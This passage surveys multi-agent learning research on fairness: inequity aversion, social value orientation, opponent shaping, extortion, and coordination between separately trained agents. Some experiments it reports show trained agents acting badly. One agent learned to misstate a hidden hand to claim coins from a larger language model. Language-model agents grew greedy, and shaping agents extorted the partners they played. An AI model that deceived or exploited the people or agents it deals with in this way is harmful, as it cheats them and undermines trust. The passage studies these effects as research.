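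If the rewards are money, a payment can make both companies better off than alternation does. Suppose the agents always use B, which pays (4, 1), and Row's company gives Column's 0.75 each round. Row's company then ends up with 3.25 per round and Column's with 1.75. Without payments, any change in how the turns are divided that helps one company hurts the other.

Strict alternation can also waste value when needs vary from day to day. Suppose Row gains an extra 5 from having its own format on even days and an extra 1 on odd days, and the reverse holds for Column. If Row's turns fall on odd days, each agent gains 1 from a turn, but if they swap days, each gains 5. Both schedules are equally fair, and simple rotation provides no way to find the better one.

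Helbing and colleagues propose a way for drivers to make such swaps. A guidance system would recommend routes that are fair on average, charge drivers who take a faster route than recommended, and pay unhurried drivers to take a slower one. The charge also discourages agents from overstating how much they value a turn, because they may then pay more than it is worth to them.

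## Training agents to care about unequal outcomes

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla got simple learners to share by cutting an agent's reward whenever it fell behind its partner. More generally, a designer can add a *social term* to the reward an agent learns from, based on how the agents' rewards compare, without changing the game. The learning algorithm maximises the sum of the game reward and the social term, but the agent's owner still collects only the game reward. Two such terms, inequity aversion and social value orientation, come from research on how people share.

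### Inequity aversion

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed *inequity aversion* in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games about money. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it for learning agents. In a group of N agents, agent i learns from

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

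Here r is the agent's latest reward from the game, and the sums run over the other agents. The formula compares running scores, e, because agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment. Each step shrinks an agent's old score by a fixed fraction and adds its new reward. The parameter α sets how much an agent loses for being behind others, and β sets how much it loses for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues describe the two terms as simplified models of envy and guilt.

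In a single round of the asymmetric freight game, a match on B gives Row 4 − 3β and Column 1 − 3α. If α is above 1/3, Column prefers a mismatch, which gives both agents zero. Column therefore always chooses S, and Row learns to do the same. But in ordinary Bach or Stravinsky, envy can leave both agents with nothing. When α is above 2, each agent prefers a mismatch to a match on its partner's favourite, so both insist on their own. Comparing scores over many rounds reduces this problem, because the totals of agents that alternate stay close.

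Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. Agents could also fine each other, which took 1 point of reward from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from its target. Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents regularly cleaned the river, but only when a large proportion of the group had the guilt term. Envy worked better in Harvest. A single envious agent was enough because it fined agents that overharvested, though the fines used up much of what the group gained.

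A smaller test gave an early sign of trouble when agents start out unequal. One agent began with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's uncollected apples. Selfish agents had no reason to press the button because it only narrowed the gap, but envious agents pressed it.

### Social value orientation

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave each agent a target for how rewards should divide between itself and everyone else. They express the division as an angle:

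θᵢ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w × |target angle − θᵢ|

At an angle of 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets the same as the others' average, and at 90° the others get everything. The agent's target angle is its *social value orientation*, and the weight w sets how much the agent loses for missing it. A match on B in the asymmetric freight game puts Row at 14° and Column at 76°, so two agents with a target of 45° would both miss it by 31°.

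McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. An equality score of 1 means identical rewards.

| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
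| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents that aimed for equal rewards earned little more than selfish ones. Populations of pure altruists earned much more, but most of their members did the work while a few collected the apples. The mixed populations did best in Cleanup on both reward and equality. But a company that deploys one agent can't choose the mixture of agents it will meet.

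A designer can also combine concern for others with concern for equality. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) does this with a function that, for two equally weighted agents, is ((r₁^ρ + r₂^ρ)/2)^(1/ρ). With fallbacks of zero, it ranks outcomes like the utilitarian rule at ρ = 1, like the Nash rule as ρ approaches 0, and like the egalitarian rule as ρ becomes very negative. In Cleanup and Harvest, Wei and colleagues report higher total rewards and more equal shares than with inequity aversion, but every agent in these experiments earned the same amount per apple.

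### Mistaking circumstances for selfishness

In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when agents' payoffs differ. They start with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Column has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Each cell gives Row's years in prison, then Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 6 | 3, 5 |
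| Row defects | 0, 8 | 2, 7 |

Defecting saves either prisoner one year whatever the other does, just as it would without the earlier conviction. If Column defects while Row cooperates, Column serves five years and Row serves three. A raw comparison of years served makes Column look like the victim, although it has taken advantage of Row.

Inequity aversion then rewards Column for defecting. When both cooperate, Column is five years worse off than Row. If Column defects, it serves one year less and Row serves two years more, so the gap shrinks to two years. Column's gain from defecting therefore rises from 1 to 1 + 3α. Row's gain from defecting falls to 1 − 3β, because defecting widens a gap in its favour. If β is above 1/3, Row always cooperates and Column always defects. Together they serve eight years, compared with seven if both cooperated. Without the earlier conviction, the same β would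 have made mutual cooperation stable.

To correct this, Demir and colleagues *normalise* each agent's running score by its own range:

normalised score = (current score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Row's sentences range from three years to none, and Column's from eight to five. Normalising scores each prisoner's longest sentence as 0 and shortest as 1. When both cooperate, each scores 0.67. When one exploits the other, the exploiter scores 1 and the victim 0. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule similarly measures each agent's gain against its own best case. Only the social term is normalised, so the prisoners also learn from their actual sentences.

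Demir and colleagues also multiplied each agent's social term by a weight specific to that agent, so that agents with more influence over the environment could have a stronger incentive to cooperate. They removed the need for every agent to see everyone's rewards. Each agent gets normalised scores directly from the agents it can see, and those agents pass on their most recent information about the rest.

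### What happened in Coins and Harvest

Demir and colleagues tested the combined method in two games. In Coins, two agents collect coins, and each agent has its own coin colour. An agent gains reward from any coin it collects, but when it takes one of its partner's coins, the partner loses more than the taker gains. In the unequal version, the high-reward agent earned 1.5 per coin and lost 3 when its partner took one of its coins, while the low-reward agent earned 0.5 and lost 1.

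Agents without a social term took coins of both colours and averaged returns of about zero. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation but worked poorly for the high-reward agent. Social value orientation helped only a little. With modified inequity aversion, both agents learned to collect only their own coins, and did so faster. Modified social value orientation also brought higher returns than the original version.

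Harvest had ten agents. Five earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5, and an agent could zap another out of the game for 25 steps. The original social terms failed in different ways:

- Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving altogether. The high-reward agents collected the remaining apples.
- Under social value orientation, both groups zapped equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that the low-reward agents were targeting them, since this reduced the difference in rewards.

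With the modified terms, both groups harvested more sustainably and the low-reward agents no longer singled out the high-reward ones. The modifications also helped when agents earned equal amounts per apple but five had a wider zapping beam. Ordinary inequity aversion increased the difference in returns between the two groups, while the modified version removed it.

These experiments show that raw equality can be a bad training signal, but they don't show which of the three changes fixed the problem, because Demir and colleagues tested them all together. The original methods had no separate weight for each type of agent, so some of the improvement may come from extra tuning.

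### Limits of normalising

Normalising makes an agent's performance comparable with its partners', but doesn't compensate for a worse starting position. A low-reward agent that picks as many apples as a high-reward one still earns a third as much. If the rewards are money, a company could reasonably object to a definition of fairness that leaves the whole difference in place.

The range itself is another weakness. In Demir and colleagues' method, each agent uses the lowest and highest running scores it has had so far. These ranges settled quickly in their experiments, where agents tried many kinds of behaviour. But suppose the freight agents match on B from the first round and never try anything else. Both agents' running scores keep rising, so each is always at its own highest score and has a normalised score of 1. The social term registers no inequality, and Column appears to be doing as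 well as it can, even though it earns 1 a round and could have earned 2.

The designer also sets the weights by hand for each game. For inequity aversion, Demir and colleagues used values from 4 to 13.5. The principle that influential agents should have larger weights doesn't determine these numbers. In one version of Coins, one agent could make only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps by taking its partner's coin. It had a weight of 8, while its ordinary partner had 13.5. Demir and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn the weights during training.

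*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by using logarithms. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected reward plus a fraction of the logarithms of the other agents' expected rewards. Doubling an agent's rewards then adds a constant and changes no decision, so the method needs no upper limit for the range. But logarithms require positive payoffs, so the paper subtracts the lowest payoff that any agent can receive. For the two prisoners, the payoffs become the years each saves compared with an eight-year sentence. Row and Column save 7 and 2 if both cooperate, or 5 and 3 if only Column defects. Column would cooperate only if it gave Row's logarithm a weight of at least 1.2, and the method allows no more than 1. Measuring each prisoner from its own worst sentence would solve this, but the designer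 would again need to know where each agent's range begins. The paper's theorem on how much altruism sustains cooperation covers only symmetric games.

### Why an owner might not want a fair agent

All these methods also rely on honest information. In the local version of Demir and colleagues' method, agents report their own normalised scores. An agent that reported a falsely low score would appear deprived, which would give partners with a guilt term a reason to hold back. An owner could get the same effect by overstating the maximum its agent could earn.

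As in Shah and Marden's proof, owners may gain by misleading their own agents. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) analyse two firms whose agents learn how much to produce. Each firm has a cost of 1/2 per unit, and the price is 1 minus total output. If both owners enter their true costs, each earns 1/36. If one owner enters 3/8 instead, its agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the first owner's profit rises to 1/32. If both owners enter the false cost that serves them best, each earns only 1/50.

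Those agents have no social term, but adding one gives owners a similar opportunity. In the freight game, Column's owner would benefit from setting α above 1/3, because Column would then hold out for S. Row's owner has no such reason to add guilt, because with β above 2/3 Row would prefer the match on S, which earns its owner 2 less per round. Self-interested owners may therefore include the envy term and leave out the guilt term. If both owners do this in ordinary Bach or Stravinsky, their agents may never match.

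Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", and a fair agent may well meet partners that exploit it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that language model agents initially inclined to cooperate became opportunistic under standard reinforcement learning. The trained agents could exploit even advanced models.

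An experiment with simulated evolution suggests that competition between owners would tend to make social terms selfish. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, gave each of 50 agents a small neural network that computed its social term from everyone's rewards. When they matched agents at random and kept the networks that earned the most for their own agents, the networks tended to become selfish. In Cleanup, these agents did no better than agents with no social term. Cooperation emerged when cooperative agents mostly met one another, or when all five players in a randomly matched group shared one social term selected for the group's total reward. Competing companies are more likely to select agents for their own returns, unless a fairer objective changes what partners learn enough to offset what the company gives up.

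## Agents that influence how others learn

A company may not want its agent to care about fairness if that costs the company money. *Opponent shaping* does not require the agent to care about fairness. A shaping agent still learns only from its own reward, but it takes into account how its behaviour affects what its partner learns. It can then act in ways that make the partner's later behaviour more useful to it. "Opponent" means any other agent, even one worth cooperating with.

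### From an ordinary learning step to LOLA

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define two agents' policies, such as probabilities or the weights of a neural network. The expected rewards V₁ and V₂ depend on both. An ordinary or *naive* learner repeatedly adjusts its own numbers in the direction that raises its own reward fastest:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

The gradient ∇₁V₁ lists how quickly V₁ changes as each number in θ₁ increases, and δ is the step size. This update treats θ₂ as fixed, although agent 2 is about to change it.

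Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, LOLA, that looks one step ahead. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is a naive learner and will move by Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂, where η is a step size. Agent 1 then tries to maximise its reward after that move, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For small moves this is roughly V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁, which leads to the LOLA step:

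θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The extra term multiplies two quantities. The first, ∇₂V₁, measures how much agent 1 would gain from each possible change in agent 2's policy. The second, ∇₁∇₂V₂, measures how much agent 1 can change the direction of agent 2's learning by adjusting its own policy.

### Why LOLA agents learn to reciprocate

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a Prisoner's Dilemma where two cooperating agents get −1 each and two defecting agents get −2 each. A lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3. An agent therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever its partner does, and 2 more if its partner cooperates instead of defecting.

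LOLA makes no difference in a single round. Column gains 1 by defecting whatever Row does, so Row cannot change the direction of Column's learning, and LOLA's extra term is zero.

This changes when agents remember the previous round. Suppose Row cooperates with probability a after Column has cooperated and with probability b after Column has defected. By cooperating, Column gives up 1 now but raises the chance that Row cooperates in the next round by a − b, which is worth 2(a − b). With the discount factor of 0.96 in these experiments, cooperating is Column's best policy if 0.96 × 2(a − b) is more than 1, which means the gap between a and b must be above about 0.52. The ordinary gradient for Row leaves out how a wider gap would change Column's policy. The LOLA term includes this effect, so it favours a wider gap, which tilts Column's next learning step towards cooperation and so benefits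 Row. When both agents learn this way, they usually end up close to *tit-for-tat*, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

In 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time and scored an average of −1.06 a round. Naive pairs learned it 20.8 per cent of the time and averaged −1.98. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled play, LOLA pairs learned tit-for-tat 66.4 per cent of the time and averaged −1.17. In Coins, about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, whereas naive agents took either colour. The LOLA share fell to about 60 per cent when each agent had to infer its partner's policy from the partner's behaviour.

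A self-interested owner would have a reason to adopt LOLA in this Prisoner's Dilemma. Two naive learners averaged −1.99 each. If one switched to LOLA, it got −1.28 and its partner got −1.54, and if both switched, each got −1.04. Switching therefore raised an agent's own score whichever rule its partner used. A more elaborate learner that expected its partner to use LOLA got −1.17 against a LOLA agent, no better than the −1.04 from using LOLA itself. Foerster and colleagues compared only rules that follow gradients and left open whether a wider search could find ways to exploit LOLA.

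### Two leaders and no follower

The same extra term is harmful in Bach or Stravinsky. Suppose the agents play single rounds in which Row picks B with probability p and Column picks B with probability q. Row's ordinary gradient is 5q − 2, and the LOLA term adds 5η(5p − 2). The table shows the push on Row when η is 0.2. Column gets an equal push towards S.

| Row's chance of B | Column's chance of B | Ordinary push towards B | LOLA term | Total |
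|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

As Column moves towards S, Row's ordinary gradient increasingly favours S too. But the more likely Row is to play B, the more it would gain if Column switched to B, so the LOLA term grows and outweighs the ordinary gradient. The agents end up choosing different options and get nothing. Naive learners starting from the same point would drift towards the mixed equilibrium, which is unstable, so a small random difference would tip them into one of the two matches.

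*The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a general explanation. It shows that LOLA and several related methods approximate a *Stackelberg strategy*, the best choice for a leader that moves first and expects the other player to make its best reply. In some games, two leaders do well together. In Stag Hunt, for example, the hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and both leaders choose the stag. Levi and colleagues call a game *non-coincidental* if two Stackelberg strategies do not form a Nash equilibrium. In such a game, each leader wrongly expects the other to follow.

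In their version of Chicken, two drivers who swerve get 0 each. If only one swerves, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each loses 100. A leader drives straight and expects to get 1, because a follower's best reply is to swerve. Two leaders both drive straight and each lose 100.

Something similar happens in a version of the Ultimatum game where one player proposes to divide 10 dollars either 5–5 or 8–2, and the other can reject the 8–2 split, leaving both with nothing. A proposer that leads offers 8–2, because the responder does better by accepting 2 than by getting 0. A responder that leads commits to rejecting 8–2, because the proposer's best reply is then to offer 5–5. If both lead, the proposer offers 8–2, the responder rejects it, and neither gets anything.

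LOLA falsely assumes that its partner is a naive learner, but this cannot be the whole reason that LOLA agents can end up worse off. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, tested this by training a pair of update rules that correctly predict each other. They used the Tandem game, where the agents choose numbers x and y and receive 2x − (x + y)² and 2y − (x + y)². Each agent gains from a larger number of its own, but a large sum lowers both payoffs. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 1 is an equilibrium, and at x = y = 0.5 both agents get 0. LOLA agents overshoot these equilibria and reach outcomes that are worse for both, and the agents with correct predictions did too.

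Correct predictions did help in the Ultimatum game. Only Willi and colleagues' method reached the 5–5 split consistently, and it did so only when the agents looked far enough ahead.

LOLA's behavior in Chicken depends on details. Willi and colleagues found that agents using the approximate step given above crashed, while agents using an exact version, which skips the small-move approximation, learned to swerve when they looked far ahead. Levi and colleagues also tested the exact version, but their agents crashed.

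Newer methods can have the same problem. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, ran a tournament that included M-FOS and SHAPER, which learn to influence a partner over many of the partner's updates instead of one. Both drove straight in Chicken, and they had the two lowest scores when each played a copy of itself. Lee, Wang and colleagues suggest this is because both had trained only against naive learners, which give way.

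### Choosing what to maximise

As a remedy, Levi and colleagues let the leader maximise a welfare function, which need not be its own reward. Each agent still assumes that its partner will make the best selfish reply, but chooses the policy that scores highest on the welfare function given that reply. When both agents do this, they call the result a *welfare equilibrium*. Levi and colleagues compared three objectives: the agent's own reward, the reward of the worse-off agent (the egalitarian function), and the smallest difference between the two rewards (the fairness function).

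The table gives the results in the Tandem game, with numbers limited to the range −2 to 3. Each cell lists the first agent's reward, then the second's.

| First agent maximises | Second agent: own reward | Second agent: egalitarian | Second agent: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | −30, −30 | −6.24, −11.24 | −6.24, −11.24 |
| Egalitarian | −11.24, −6.24 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Fairness | −11.24, −6.24 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

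A selfish leader expects its partner to keep the sum at 1, so it picks the largest number available, 3. If both agents do this, each gets 6 − 36 = −30. Whatever the partner maximises, an agent gets more with one of the other two objectives than with the selfish one, so even a purely self-interested owner should reject the selfish objective here.

No objective worked in every game. In Chicken, the egalitarian function leads both drivers to swerve about 99 per cent of the time, and each loses about 0.01 on average. In Bach or Stravinsky, it scores the two matches equally because the worse-off agent gets the same in both. Levi and colleagues therefore use the fairness function, which leads both agents to the mixed equilibrium. With payoffs of 2 and 1 for a match, each agent gets about 0.67. This is fair but wasteful, since even an agent that always gave way would get 1. The fairness function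 does not penalise this waste because it scores only the gap between the rewards.

Since the right objective depends on the game and the partner, Levi and colleagues designed a procedure called *welfare function search*:

1. The agent starts a batch of training runs and assigns each a welfare function at random.
2. In each run, a shaping method such as LOLA learns to maximise that function.
3. The agent records how much of its *own* reward each run ended with, and resets all policies.
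4. For each new run, it draws one past result at random for every welfare function and adopts the function with the best draw.

Levi and colleagues tested the search in Chicken, using batches of 100 runs with 1,000 learning steps each. Against a naive learner, the agent soon settled on maximising its own reward and did as well as LOLA. When two searching agents met, both abandoned that objective for a mixture of the other two and avoided the crash. The owner gives up nothing, because the agent keeps a fair objective only if it benefits the owner. But the agents need to replay the whole relationship from scratch several times, and a crash in an early run must do no lasting harm. The search is also limited to the three functions on its list, none of which leads to anything like a shared coin flip in a single round of Bach or Stravinsky.

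The egalitarian and fairness functions also depend on how each agent's rewards are scaled. Levi and colleagues propose measuring each reward against what the agent would get as a leader with an obliging follower, and dividing by what it loses when both lead. In the asymmetric freight game, this measures Row's reward against a best of 4 and Column's against a best of 2, much as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does. The matches then tie, because in each one agent gets its best and the other gets half of its best. An egalitarian agent would again have no reason to prefer either.

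### Extortion that turns into cooperation

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Row can do better than tit-for-tat against a partner that adapts. Suppose Row cooperates 55 per cent of the time after Column has cooperated and never after Column has defected. With Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, this gap of 0.55 is just large enough that Column does best by cooperating. Column then averages −1.9 a round, slightly more than the −2 it would get by defecting, while Row averages −0.55, well above the −1 from mutual cooperation. This is *extortion*, a policy that makes cooperation worthwhile for the partner but gives most of the gain to the player using it. William Press and Freeman Dyson analysed such policies in 2012.

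Shaping methods learn extortion on their own. In DUOS, a method from Lee, Wang and colleagues, after each match a network uses the agent's experience to change the agent's policy. After 50 matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a naive learner, the learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. When Lee, Wang and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds, so DUOS had won the learner's cooperation by the way it changed its policy over time.

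When two copies of DUOS played each other, both cooperated in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds. Its designers had partly built this in. Copies of DUOS made up 40 per cent of its training partners, and in those matches each copy was trained on the average of both rewards.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got cooperation without such sharing and without telling agents how their partners learn. Their agents played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, half of them with another learner and half with a partner that followed a fixed policy. Each fixed policy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learners remembered the whole game but did not know which kind of partner they had. They came to cooperate with each other under two learning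 algorithms.

Weis and colleagues then trained agents in separate stages to find out why. Agents trained only with fixed partners learned to identify the kind of policy they faced and adopt the best reply within a single game. The network's weights did not change during the game, so the adaptation came entirely from its use of memory.

This ability made the agents vulnerable to extortion. When Weis and colleagues froze one of them and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to exploit the frozen agent's tendency to adapt and pushed it into cooperating on unfair terms.

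In the last stage, two extortionate agents played each other. Each made cooperation the more rewarding choice for the other, so both cooperated more as a game went on. Training then reinforced this behaviour, and over many games the pair moved to mutual cooperation. Some pairs trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, later went back to defecting. This did not happen with the other algorithm, which trains a network to predict the game and uses it to plan.

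Two further experiments support the explanation. When Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start who their partner was, the agents no longer had to adapt during a game, and they learned to defect on each other. Agents that trained only with another learner also learned to defect, because they had no varied partners to adapt to. Uncertainty about their partners therefore helped agents cooperate, which is encouraging for companies whose agents will meet strangers. However, the fixed partners in these experiments were simple, and all the tests used the Prisoner's Dilemma.

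### Shaping between language models

LOLA is impractical for large language models because its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues instead adapted *Advantage Alignment*, which needs only a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than the agent's average result. Ordinary learning reinforces an action in proportion to its advantage A₁. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

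A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the extra term, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over all earlier rounds k. If agent 1 has been doing well, the rule reinforces actions that help its partner. If it has been doing badly, the rule reinforces actions that hurt its partner. Suppose that β and γ are both 1 and that an action costs agent 1 half a point and its partner a full point. After earlier advantages that add up to −2, the action scores −0.5 + (−1)(−2) = 1.5, so the agent learns to retaliate even at a cost. After advantages that add up to 2, the same action scores −2.5.

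Piche and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three games: a Prisoner's Dilemma with disguised labels, a game of dividing hats, books and balls, and Trust-and-Split. In Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins in every round. Each secretly receives rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values a coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. The agents each send one message and then state how many coins they want. If their requests add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. Their combined score is highest when they tell the truth and give every coin to the agent with the winning hand.

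The shift to greed under ordinary reinforcement learning occurred in all three games, with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other the truth about their hands and then each asked for everything. The table gives the average rewards per round for three ways of training Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Training | With a copy | Against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's reward |
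|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Ordinary, sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents that trained on the sum of both rewards did best with copies of themselves but were easy to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment kept most of the gain from cooperation and lost little to greedy partners. They were reciprocal rather than generous, because they also exploited the unconditionally cooperative agents, earning 44.9 while those agents earned 37.1.

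A stronger test is to train a new agent specifically to beat a fixed one. When the fixed agent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to misstate which hand had won and claim the coins, and the larger model accepted this. The new agent found no way to exploit an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, and learned to cooperate with it.

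The method isn't yet dependable. In two of eight training runs, the agents still learned to act greedily, and all three runs with a different model, Olmo3 7B, ended in malformed output. Like Phi-Actor-Critic, the method needs agents to share private information during training, in this case their advantages. Lee, Wang and colleagues excluded the original small-network version of Advantage Alignment from the 2026 tournament because it failed their reproduction tests.

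In Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi's *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), only one of the two language models, the shaper, learned to influence how the other learned. Both were copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and they played five episodes of 20 rounds each. The other model updated after every episode. The shaper updated only after all five, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its behaviour in one episode affected its partner in the next.

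| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In Stag Hunt, 90 per cent of ordinary pairs settled on the worse equilibrium, but the shaper consistently led its partner to the better one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper exploited its partner almost completely. The two agents cooperated with each other only when the experimenters changed the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward. When the shaper was instead given the sum of both agents' rewards, it cooperated while its partner defected.

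Chicken is the closest of these games to Bach or Stravinsky. Ordinary learners averaged 2, but in each run one driver learned to go straight and the other to swerve, and which did which was down to chance. With a shaper, the outcome was just as efficient, but the shaper always went straight. It kept this advantage even against partners that began with only about a 25 per cent chance of swerving. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test two shapers against each other, the case in which Levi and colleagues predict a crash.

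### When both agents cannot get what they press for

Mutual extortion can end well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each agent presses the other to cooperate, and both do well if both give in. In Bach or Stravinsky, each agent presses the other to give up its own favourite option, but they choose the same option only if exactly one yields, and equal pressure does not determine which one will.

Most of the successes in this research come from games with a single cooperative outcome that both agents would recognise, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins and Stag Hunt. The Chicken game in the 2026 tournament also has such an outcome, because the total payoff is largest when both drivers swerve and get 3 each. A version of DUOS that trained only with copies of itself learned to swerve in this game, but this doesn't show that it could settle a dispute over who should give way.

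Piche and colleagues' division games look more like bargaining, but they too have an obvious solution. In Trust-and-Split, each agent has the winning hand equally often on average, so giving the coins to whoever values them more produces both the largest total and equal rewards of 50. If one agent had the winning hand in four rounds out of five, the same rule would still produce the largest total, but the agents would average 80 and 20. The second agent might reasonably hold out for a larger share, and its partner might reasonably treat this as greed and retaliate. Because the experimenters dealt the hands evenly, their agents never had to distinguish a reasonable demand for a larger share from greed.

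## When separately trained agents meet

Developers usually test cooperating agents in *self-play*, where each agent plays with its training partner or a copy of itself. The freight agents will instead meet in *cross-play*, which pairs agents that trained separately. This matters because agents that train together can develop a private code. If a signal could equally well mean "go" or "wait", a pair earns the same reward with either meaning and learns one by chance. Another pair may learn the opposite meaning, and the conflict can't be detected from either pair's self-play score.

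Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how well separately trained agents play together in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players cannot see their own cards, so they rely on a limited number of hints from a partner who can. They trained 12 agents with a leading method of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

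### Conventions that do not depend on labels

Coordinating with a stranger without practicing together is called *zero-shot coordination*. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and get 1 point if they choose the same lever, so picking at random earns 0.1 on average. If a match on one of the levers is worth only 0.9, picking at random among the other nine earns about 0.11. But the 0.9 lever is the only one both players can single out without names or numbers, so they can both choose it and earn 0.9 every time. Agents trained together in self-play never learn to choose it, because they can settle on a lever worth 1.

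*Other-play* changes the training objective so that agents learn to choose the odd lever. If J is the expected shared reward and π₁ and π₂ are the two policies, self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In practice, the training program shuffles the labels separately for each agent in every episode, so a code that depends on them stops working. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours of the cards.

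| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard with an extra card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play also helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Other-play requires developers to know the game's symmetries and to agree to use the method. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) that even then it can fail when several incompatible policies score equally well. They proved that adding a shared rule for breaking ties solves the problem as Hu and colleagues had posed it, but they considered this unsatisfactory because zero-shot coordination is meant to work without arbitrary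 rules agreed in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) removes the need to know the symmetries by learning them from interaction. Its method coordinated much better than ordinary other-play but still failed in a game with two levers.

Hu and colleagues assumed that both agents receive the same reward. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) extends the objective to agents with different rewards by letting each maximise its own average reward over random relabellings. This helps little in Bach or Stravinsky. Because Row gets more from B, swapping the names B and S leaves the game unchanged only if the agents also swap places. A policy that stays the same under this double swap can be defined only in terms of insisting on one's own favourite or yielding to the partner's. If both agents insist with probability x, each expects 3x(1 − x) + 2x(1 − x) = 5x(1 − x), which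 is at most 1.25. That is barely above the 1.2 from the mixed equilibrium, and it isn't stable, because an agent whose partner insists half the time does better by always insisting.

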